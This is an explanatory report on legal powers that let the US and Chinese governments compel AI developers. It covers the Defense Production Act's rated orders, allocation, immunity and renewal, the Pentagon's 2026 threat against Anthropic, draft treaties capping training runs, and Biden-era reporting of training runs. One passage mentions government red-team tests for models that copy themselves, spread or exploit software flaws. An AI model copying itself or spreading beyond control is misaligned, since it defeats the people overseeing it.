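# Legal powers that compel private AI firms into state service in the United States and China

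## What does it mean to compel a private AI firm into state service?

A government compels a firm when it legally requires the firm to act for the state and penalizes refusal. Governments have done this to steelworks, shipyards, railways and telephone companies, mostly in wartime, and many have standing laws that let them direct a company without buying it. Those laws now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because private companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are called frontier AI developers and include Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

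The state was more closely involved in developing earlier military technologies. In the early age of computing, the US Defense Department was the main draw for skilled people, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). Universities and private laboratories now lead in AI, and several American and Chinese companies each spend more per year on AI research than the US government spends on research in mathematics and computer science. Governments can buy missiles from contractors that live largely on government orders, but to get a frontier model they have to go to a company that has many other customers and sometimes its own views on how military and intelligence agencies should use the model.

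### Seven ways to obtain a firm's work

The mildest way for a state to get work from a private firm is to buy it. When a city offers a company a contract to resurface a road, the company can decline. Subsidies are voluntary too, even when they come from a law better known for its orders. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 US statute that lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. Nobody ordered a refinery to do anything. Because the statute also covers loans, grants and purchases, news that a president has "used the Defense Production Act" doesn't establish whether any company was compelled.

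A request can be refused. If a police officer asks a shopkeeper for last night's camera footage, the shopkeeper may hand it over or tell the officer to come back with a warrant. Officials who make requests therefore rely on goodwill, patriotism or the recipient's wish to stay on good terms.

A government can also pressure a firm by threatening to stop buying from it, as when a school district tells its caterer that it will not renew the contract unless the menus change. The Pentagon has used this kind of pressure on AI developers. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Defense Department AI contracts include, within 180 days, standard language permitting "any lawful use" (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). A developer that disliked the clause could still legally decline the contract, however much revenue it lost.

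Compulsion starts when the law requires a company to report information, such as details of its factories, stocks or computers. In an executive order since rescinded, the Biden administration used the DPA to make AI companies report on their training runs, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a duty does not require a company to build or sell anything for the state. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a government notice of a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. A survey like this counts as compulsion only if the law penalizes companies for leaving questions blank.

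Compulsory priority requires a company to serve the state before its other customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists baby formula deliveries among the things that US administrations have sped up this way. Rozenshtein explains that a priority order to an AI developer would put the government ahead of other users of the company's application programming interface, the channel through which customers' software sends work to the model. The government would get the same product as everyone else, but sooner, and part of the burden would fall on the other customers, who would have to wait.

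Compelled new work goes further, because the firm must make something it does not offer to anyone, as if a furniture maker were ordered to produce stretchers. In the best-known recent attempt in the technology business, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. Rozenshtein compares these cases to a possible order to retrain a model, but notes that the DPA expressly grants power to compel and so would give the government firmer footing than the FBI had.

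Seizure is the most extreme form of compulsion. A city uses a mild form of this power when it takes a house to build a road and pays the owner. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that the president had no authority to do so.

These seven methods are ordered by their legal force, not by how much they hurt the firm. A supplier that earns most of its income from one ministry may fear losing a contract far more than having to answer a compulsory questionnaire. The stronger powers also make the weaker ones more effective. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He had not yet issued an order, but this was more than a request. James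 Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has observed that having a legal power available can be enough to give a government leverage. Rozenshtein applies the point to Hegseth, who needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Counting only formal orders therefore misses cases in which a state used its legal powers to get its way without issuing one.

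### What a firm under orders can lose

A firm under pressure from the state may lose the ability to refuse, control over how its product is used, or the freedom to tell outsiders what is happening. A single order can take away all three, but firms lose some and keep others more often than one might expect.

A firm compelled into state service first loses the choice to refuse, and for many products that is the only choice that matters. A baker who must serve the army before other customers cannot turn it away, but has little reason to worry about what the army does with the bread.

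A general-purpose AI model is different, since the same model can summarize a supply manual or help pick a target. Developers limit how their models are used through usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Under a priority order that left those restrictions in place, Anthropic would lose only its choice of whom to serve first. An order to supply the model without the restrictions would reduce its control over how the model is used. A firm can also give up that control without being compelled. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the threat to Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

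The freedom to tell outsiders about a demand covers customers, journalists, legislators, foreign governments and often most of the firm's own staff. A bank that receives a secret court order about a customer's account has to hand over the records and keep serving the customer without revealing the order. The threat against Anthropic in February 2026 was public. Lawyers were analyzing it in print the day after the meeting, and the company's critics and defenders could argue openly over the legal merits. If the same demand had come with a duty of silence, outsiders would have seen a model on sale under its published terms and would have had no particular reason to think that a different version existed.

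### Nominally private firms

A nominally private firm has private owners who appoint its managers and take its profits, but the state can direct its work. The term applies where officials can single out a firm and tell it what to make, whom to serve or on what conditions. It doesn't cover general obligations such as taxes and safety rules, because it would then describe every company. It is also a matter of degree, since the state might be able to direct one line of a company's business but none of the rest.

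Opinions differ on how far US developers already fit the description. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the possibility of a single government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). It notes that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts, and also lets it control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Read literally, these powers could bring about something close to nationalization without a change in ownership. The paper adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

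*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the statute more narrowly, as a law mainly about filling government orders first. It considers outright nationalization very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the US government's inexperience at running such operations, and it expects a public-private partnership in which the companies make money. Part of its reasoning is that a government that wants the best work from a few thousand highly mobile specialists has good reason to prefer willing partners to resentful ones. This gives officials a reason not to use a power, but it doesn't settle whether they have it.

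### What an AI agreement would ask of companies

An AI agreement is a treaty or other accord between states that limits AI development or sets conditions on it. No ambitious agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs while it trains a model. The coalition would forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The cap is low by the standards of 2025, when training DeepSeek's R1 model had already taken about four times as many operations.

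Each state in this draft treaty promises not to conduct a forbidden run itself and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. The second promise is there to cover companies. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the ban reaches a developer in Shanghai or San Francisco only through its own country's laws and police. Companies also own many of the things that inspectors would look for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names two main kinds of violation, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, and a private business could commit either.

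A developer that considered breaking such a rule on its own initiative would face the usual legal and commercial deterrents. Regulators could fine it, and people it had harmed or shareholders it had misled could sue. Customers could leave, particularly businesses with reputations to protect. The developer would also constantly risk exposure, because a large training run involves many employees and suppliers and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues rely on this risk of exposure in their proposal. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, and they propose that governments interview those people and run whistleblower programs. A developer can also refuse if an investor or foreign partner proposes an illegal run, and the law would support its refusal.

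State orders may remove the usual restraints on a private AI firm. A government that has ordered a training run is unlikely to fine the firm for it, and legislators can bar lawsuits over acts a firm performed under orders. State contracts can make up for lost customers. A secrecy rule can keep employees quiet, and a penalty for refusal takes away the firm's option to decline. How far an order removes these restraints depends on the statute behind it and on whether a court will hear the firm's objections.

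People who design international AI agreements have considered the state's role in covert AI projects, but not always the company's. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to their draft agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that major future AI projects will involve states, and it plans for governments that spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it.

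### The two legal systems

China's best-known power of this kind is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The duty applies to a private AI developer just as it does to a bank or a university, even without a contract. China also pursues military-civil fusion, a national strategy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. The strategy is a policy rather than a single statute, and much of it works through money and contracts, which are among the milder forms of compulsion.

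The United States relies chiefly on the DPA, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War and has repeatedly renewed. By February 2026, the Congressional Research Service had counted at least 53 reauthorizations, as well as two lapses in the past 40 years. The president can use the Act to put government orders first, pay for new production and demand information from businesses. Schadlow quotes former Senator Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", and a retired congressman with long experience of defense, who admitted that virtually nobody understands it, himself included. Most of the Act's powers were due to end on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding measure, moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production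 Starts* reported that the measure became law 28 days before the fiscal year ended.

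## What can the US government order a company to do under the Defense Production Act?

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the US government can make a company accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. It can also direct how the company distributes what it makes. It cannot use the Act to take over the company, although it could take property during the Act's first three years.

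### The lost power of seizure

The Act originally had seven titles, or parts. Title II let the president requisition property, which meant seizing it and paying the owner. Three others covered wages and prices, labor disputes, and consumer credit. Congress let these four titles lapse in 1953. The three still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service, are Title I on priorities and allocations, Title III on expanding production, and Title VII on general provisions.

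President Truman still had the requisition power when he seized the steel mills, but he did not use it. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Act's procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis, and relied instead on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure.

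Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later courts. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labor disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. Under Jackson's approach, a Title I order to an AI developer starts from a strong position because Congress has expressly authorized such orders. A president who tried to seize the developer under the DPA would lack that authorization.

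The president can still seize a company's facilities under another law, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of the company's plant, mine or other facility if it refuses. No court has decided whether a trained AI model is an "article" under Section 18.

### How an agency places a rated order

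Section 101(a) of the DPA covers contracts that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president can put such a contract ahead of a company's other work, and can require any company capable of the work to accept the contract. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid giving the government priority by refusing the contract. Congress excluded employment contracts from the section, so the president can order a developer to do a piece of work but cannot use Title I to stop its researchers from resigning.

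Presidents delegate most of these powers to departments. In 2012 President Obama divided the Title I powers by type of resource, giving food to the Department of Agriculture, energy to the Department of Energy, health supplies to the Department of Health and Human Services, and so on. In September 2026 President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). The Department of Commerce holds the powers over all resources not assigned to another department, including computers and most software.

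Commerce exercises its share of this authority through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commerce lets several other agencies, including the Defense Department, place rated orders. A rated order is a contract or order under Title I that a company must accept and perform ahead of its other business, unless a listed exception applies. An agency can use one only for a program that a senior official has found to serve the national defense. Congress's definition of national defense extends beyond weapons to include energy production, space, homeland security, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

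A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order, but the buyer must add a rating, a specific delivery date and an authorized signature. The buyer must also include a statement, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, telling the supplier that "you are required to follow all the provisions" of the priorities system. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date, because the supplier needs a specific date to work out which other orders to reschedule.

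There are two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must put a DO order ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order ahead of both. The Defense Department reserves DX for a short list of its most urgent programs, which the secretary or deputy secretary approves. Suppliers schedule orders with the same rating by delivery date. They have to rearrange their schedules only if they can't otherwise deliver a rated order on time, so a factory with spare capacity may be able to fill one without delaying other customers.

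The regulation has long given a supplier fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can set a shorter limit, down to six hours if a disaster has happened and twelve if one is imminent.

### When a company can refuse

Under the regulation reproduced in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company generally "shall accept every rated order received" and must fill it regardless of what other orders it has accepted. The company may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms.

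The supplier must reject a rated order as written if it cannot meet the delivery date. It must also reject a DO order that would delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay a DX order it has already accepted. In each case it must offer the earliest date on which it can deliver. Being fully booked with unrated work is not a valid reason to reject an order, because the supplier has to postpone that work.

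The supplier may also choose to reject an order on any of five grounds, so long as it treats its customers alike:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
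- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

The ground for refusing orders for items a company does not supply is particularly important for AI developers. A company that sells access to a model could hardly use this ground to refuse an order for that access, but it could try to use it to refuse an order for a model it has never offered. Whether such a refusal would hold up became an urgent question in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

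These grounds for rejecting an order give a company limited protection. They come from Commerce's regulation, not the Act, and the regulation makes them available "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Commerce could therefore set one aside in a particular case, and the company would then have to argue that the order went beyond the Act itself. Section 101(a) of the Act has no exception for items that a company does not normally sell. It requires only that the president find the company capable of performing the contract.

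### What refusal costs

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime under section 103 of the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for a convicted organization to $200,000. The Selective Service Act has heavier penalties for refusing the military orders it covers, with fines of up to $50,000 and up to three years in prison.

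These fines are too small to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The threat of prison might matter to the executives who made the decision, but prosecutors would have to prove that they acted willfully, and a manager who rejected an order in good faith on one of the five grounds would have a defense. The government's more practical option is to ask a federal court, under section 706, to order the company to comply. If the company ignored the court, it would be in contempt, and a judge could raise the fines daily until it complied. The company could argue at the same hearing that the rated order was unlawful.

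### An example: computing time at a cloud provider

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use 10,000 AI chips for 30 days from March 1. A cloud provider owns 50,000 such chips and regularly rents them out in large clusters. Commercial customers have booked all but 2,000 of them for March. The department sends a DO-rated order for an approved program and offers to pay the provider's usual rate.

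The provider has no good grounds for rejecting the order. It sells this service every week, the buyer accepts its terms, and the only obstacle is its unrated bookings. It must accept within fifteen working days and free another 8,000 chips. The regulation lets the provider choose which customers to displace. An AI developer halfway through a training run could be displaced and lose a month of computing time, even though it received no order itself.

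Now suppose government agencies with earlier DO orders have already booked 45,000 of the chips. The provider can free only the other 5,000, so it must reject the March 1 date and offer the earliest date it could supply all 10,000. If the department had used a DX rating, the provider would have had to displace the earlier DO orders too.

If the provider also needs new networking equipment to fill the order, it must put the department's rating on its own order to the equipment maker. The equipment maker must do the same with its suppliers, and they with theirs, "throughout the entire supply chain" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), so a single order can compel companies that the department doesn't know about.

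The department gets only computing time from this order, not a model or the provider's agreement to train one. If the department wanted the provider's engineers to write a new kind of training software, the provider could answer that it does not perform that service.

### Allocation

The allocation power lets the government control supply without placing a purchase order. Section 101(a) allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

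Commerce's regulation provides for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that officials expect to place later. A directive requires it to take or stop taking a particular action. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may be put to a particular use. In the cloud example, officials might use a set-aside to make the provider keep a fifth of its chips free, a directive to forbid it to rent to a certain class of customer, or an allotment to cap the chip-hours available for generating video.

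The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with every allocation order, without raising its prices or changing its terms. The regulation has no equivalent of the five optional grounds for rejecting a rated order. A company that can't fully comply must notify Commerce, explain why and do as much as it can.

Under section 101(b), the president may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the section requires them only for controlling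 civilian distribution. The Pentagon can therefore place a rated order for an aircraft engine without showing that engines are scarce, but the government would need both findings before it rationed engines among airlines.

How the limit would apply to computing is less clear. Section 101(a) covers materials, services and facilities, while the limit in section 101(b) mentions only a "material". AI chips are plainly materials, but rented time on them looks more like a service, so government lawyers could argue that officials may ration it without any finding of scarcity. The provider could reply that the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use. No court has had to choose between these readings.

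Courts have had few chances to consider such questions because the government has rarely used allocation. The main example is the Controlled Materials Plan, which ran from mid-1951 until 1953, during the Korean War. Every quarter, officials divided the country's steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies, which passed their shares on to manufacturers. A company without an allotment could have trouble getting any of these metals. After the war, the government largely went back to priorities. The Defense Department has for years estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders annually, most of them routine and little noticed outside the supply chain.

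During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials again relied mainly on priorities. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services placed a rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, and both the Trump and Biden administrations gave priority to vaccine-related contracts. Officials used allocation less. President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the scarcity test, and that April FEMA barred exporters from shipping certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves abroad without its approval. The order kept goods in the country but did not create anything like the wartime system for metals. If the government tried to ration computing power among AI developers today, it would have broad statutory authority but very little recent practice to follow.

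### Money and voluntary agreements

Title III of the Act covers loans, grants and purchases, which are meant to help companies expand production. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

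Some of the money is going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The criticism is about spending, but the wide definition also matters for Title I because officials rely on it when they issue rated orders.

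Title VII contains various other powers. Section 705, which the Biden administration used for its AI reporting requirement, lets the government demand information from companies. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements, under government supervision, that might otherwise break antitrust law. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Hegseth in which President Trump used that wording. The finding allows companies to start making such agreements but does not require them to.

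### Protection from lawsuits

A company that serves the government first may have to break contracts with other customers. In the cloud example, the customers who lost 8,000 chips might sue the provider. Section 707 protects a company from damages or penalties for any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the DPA. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a company does not have to be sure an order is legal before obeying it.

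The Act's liability defense works best against customers whose orders were pushed back. In the 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because its suppliers were busy with military production for the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $25 million. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned the verdict. The judges held that the manufacturer could rely on the Act even when officials had asked informally for priority, because informal requests were an established part of how the government ran the priorities program.

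Courts have been less favorable to companies that wanted the government to cover their losses. Hercules and several other chemical companies made Agent Orange, a defoliant, for the US military during the Vietnam War. The government set the specifications and used the DPA to require production. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules and another manufacturer then asked the government to reimburse them, arguing in part that section 707 implied a promise to do so.

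In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to make the government reimburse the manufacturers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity". A company can use it as a defense when sued, but not to recover its costs from the government if it settles or loses. Government lawyers had argued that the immunity covers only claims by customers whose orders were displaced, while the manufacturers thought that it also covered claims by people whom the product had injured. The Court found no need to decide. An AI company that trained or supplied a model under orders would therefore have good protection against claims by displaced customers, but much less certainty if the model injured somebody.

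The pandemic also raised the question of what counts as an order. On April 28, 2020, with outbreaks closing meat plants across the country, President Trump issued an executive order that gave the secretary of agriculture Title I powers over meat and poultry. The secretary urged plants to stay open but did not formally order any of them to operate. Workers who had caught COVID-19, and relatives of workers who had died, sued Tyson Foods in state courts in Iowa and Texas. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had acted under the direction of federal officers.

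Two federal appeals courts rejected this argument, in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). The Iowa workers had fallen ill before the president signed any order. The judges also distinguished between encouraging a company to keep working and directing it to do so. The rulings decided which courts would hear the cases and did not interpret section 707, but they suggest that a company can't rely on a president's general statement to claim that its own business decision was compliance. McDonnell Douglas, by contrast, could show that officials were running a priorities program and had asked for specific work. A cautious AI developer would want any demand in writing, with a priority rating, before it broke a commitment to another customer.

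### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act has always been temporary. In a stopgap funding law, Congress postponed its expiry to December 11 with a single sentence that changed the date in section 717 of the Act.

A further funding extension would not necessarily renew the DPA, because the funding deadline and the DPA's expiry date are in different provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which was in draft on December 8, would continue stopgap funding until March 19, 2027. To keep the Act in force, Congress would also have to change the date in section 717.

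Four sections of the act never expire: section 707, which provides immunity; section 708, which covers voluntary agreements; section 721, the basis for government screening of foreign investment; and section 104, which limits the president's powers. Section 104 rules out wage and price controls unless Congress approves them first. It also prevents officials from using Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a presidential designee authorizes it, and Congress has added no similar safeguard for AI.

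If the rest of the Act expired, the government would lose its main authority to place new rated orders, but it could still use other laws to obtain military supplies. The Act lapsed in October 1990, during the Gulf crisis, and was not restored until August 1991. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that used the Selective Service Act and related laws to keep military orders moving. Those laws are still in force, but they are less useful for civilian emergencies because they deal with supplies for the armed forces.

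The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031, and change Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. Its best-known change would let the president use Title I only to respond to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared.

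The bill's text supports applying the emergency requirement only to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, because the requirement appears in section 101(b), which deals only with those controls. Read literally, the bill would let the Pentagon send an AI developer a rated order in peacetime with no declared emergency. The president would only have to consider the contract "necessary", whereas "appropriate" is enough today. The Congressional Research Service instead reads the emergency requirement as a condition on all of Title I. That would be a major legal restriction, but it might not restrain a president much in practice, since dozens of declared national emergencies are in force at any given time.

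Other changes in the bill are clearer. Controls on the civilian market could last one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The maximum fine in section 103 would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Anyone challenging an action under the Act would have to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This would bring a faster ruling from a higher court but skip the trial court, where a company could normally call witnesses and demand documents.

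The bill would also let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If a court read that phrase to include the priorities regulation, an agency buying such a technology could waive the supplier's right to reject an order for something it does not sell.

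## How was the Act used to make developers report frontier AI training?

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers tell the government about their largest training runs. The Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the Act, which deals only with information. It sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed to make them report every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order behind both measures in January 2025, before quarterly reporting had begun.

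### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information from "any person", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of how well US industry could support the national defense. The Commerce Department conducts these studies by sending companies compulsory questionnaires called industrial base surveys.

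Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Willfully failing to answer carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as refusing a rated order. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, as it can with a rated order. H.R. 7688, the pending renewal bill, would raise the maximum fine for either offense to $100,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also stop the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information.

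The Paperwork Reduction Act also gives companies a defense. Under it, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. Commerce already had a number for its industrial base surveys and planned to use it for AI surveys.

If a company asks the government to keep its answers confidential, officials may not publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Section 705 does not stop a company from discussing its own answers, although a separate secrecy duty might.

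### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the secretary of commerce to collect two kinds of report. The first concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained, general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

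Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to report on several subjects, which Commerce later listed in the Federal Register (2024):

- **Training:** current and planned work on the model, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-team tests:** the results, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

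Commerce was particularly interested in red-team results on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, copy itself or spread, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

The second kind of report covered large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider might therefore have to report even if it had never trained a model.

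The order set provisional thresholds and required Commerce to update them as the technology changed. The reporting requirement covered a model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It covered a cluster if the machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

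The main thresholds for models and clusters are closely related. In practice, a training run uses only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a cluster rated at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

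The same cluster would reach lower thresholds much sooner:

| Training run | Time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations (the order's threshold for biological models) | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations (the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues) | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations (the order's general threshold) | 29 days |

A cluster of this size would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, measured by their top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A developer with half as many chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days, and would have to report the training run but not the cluster. A company with a full-sized cluster would have to report it even if it used the cluster only to serve customers and had no training run to report.

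Few companies exceeded the thresholds when the order took effect. In September 2024, Commerce estimated the number at between zero and 15, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The order was mainly preparation for the next generation of models.

### The first survey

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent the first survey on January 26, 2024. It went to companies that BIS believed were building, or intended to build, models that might meet the order's definition. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

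The survey could only partly achieve that aim. Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written the common standard it was due to produce for carrying them out. Two companies could therefore report passing a test for the same danger after using very different methods. A company with alarming results also met its legal duty by reporting them, and Section 4.2 did not make it wait for government approval before releasing the model.

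BIS did collect answers, but their confidentiality leaves outsiders unable to judge how complete or useful they were.

### The proposed quarterly reports

The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have replaced the single survey with a permanent system. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign company that rented American servers could fall outside the definition. Commerce was working on a separate draft rule for cloud companies whose customers included foreign AI developers.

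Under the proposal, a covered company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had conducted a training run above the threshold, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer, although it could ask for more time to clarify. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

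Suppose a developer planned in April to start a large training run in September. It would notify BIS by April 15, and BIS could have detailed answers by early summer. But if the developer decided on the run a week after April 15 and trained the model throughout May, it would not have to tell BIS until July 15. On the cluster described above, the run would already be over. Developers usually plan their largest runs much further ahead, so the gap would have mattered mostly for a company that wanted to exploit it.

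BIS kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for models but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center, so fast links between two sites could make them one reportable cluster. BIS would use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

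The proposal also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a common step in AI training, counted as two operations. A developer that counted it as one might put a run at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and wrongly think it exempt, when BIS's figure would be 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, also counted as training.

The questions were much less precisely defined than the thresholds. BIS had to ask about the subjects in Biden's order, but its questions "may not be limited to" them. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointed out that this would let the bureau adapt its questions as models and testing methods changed.

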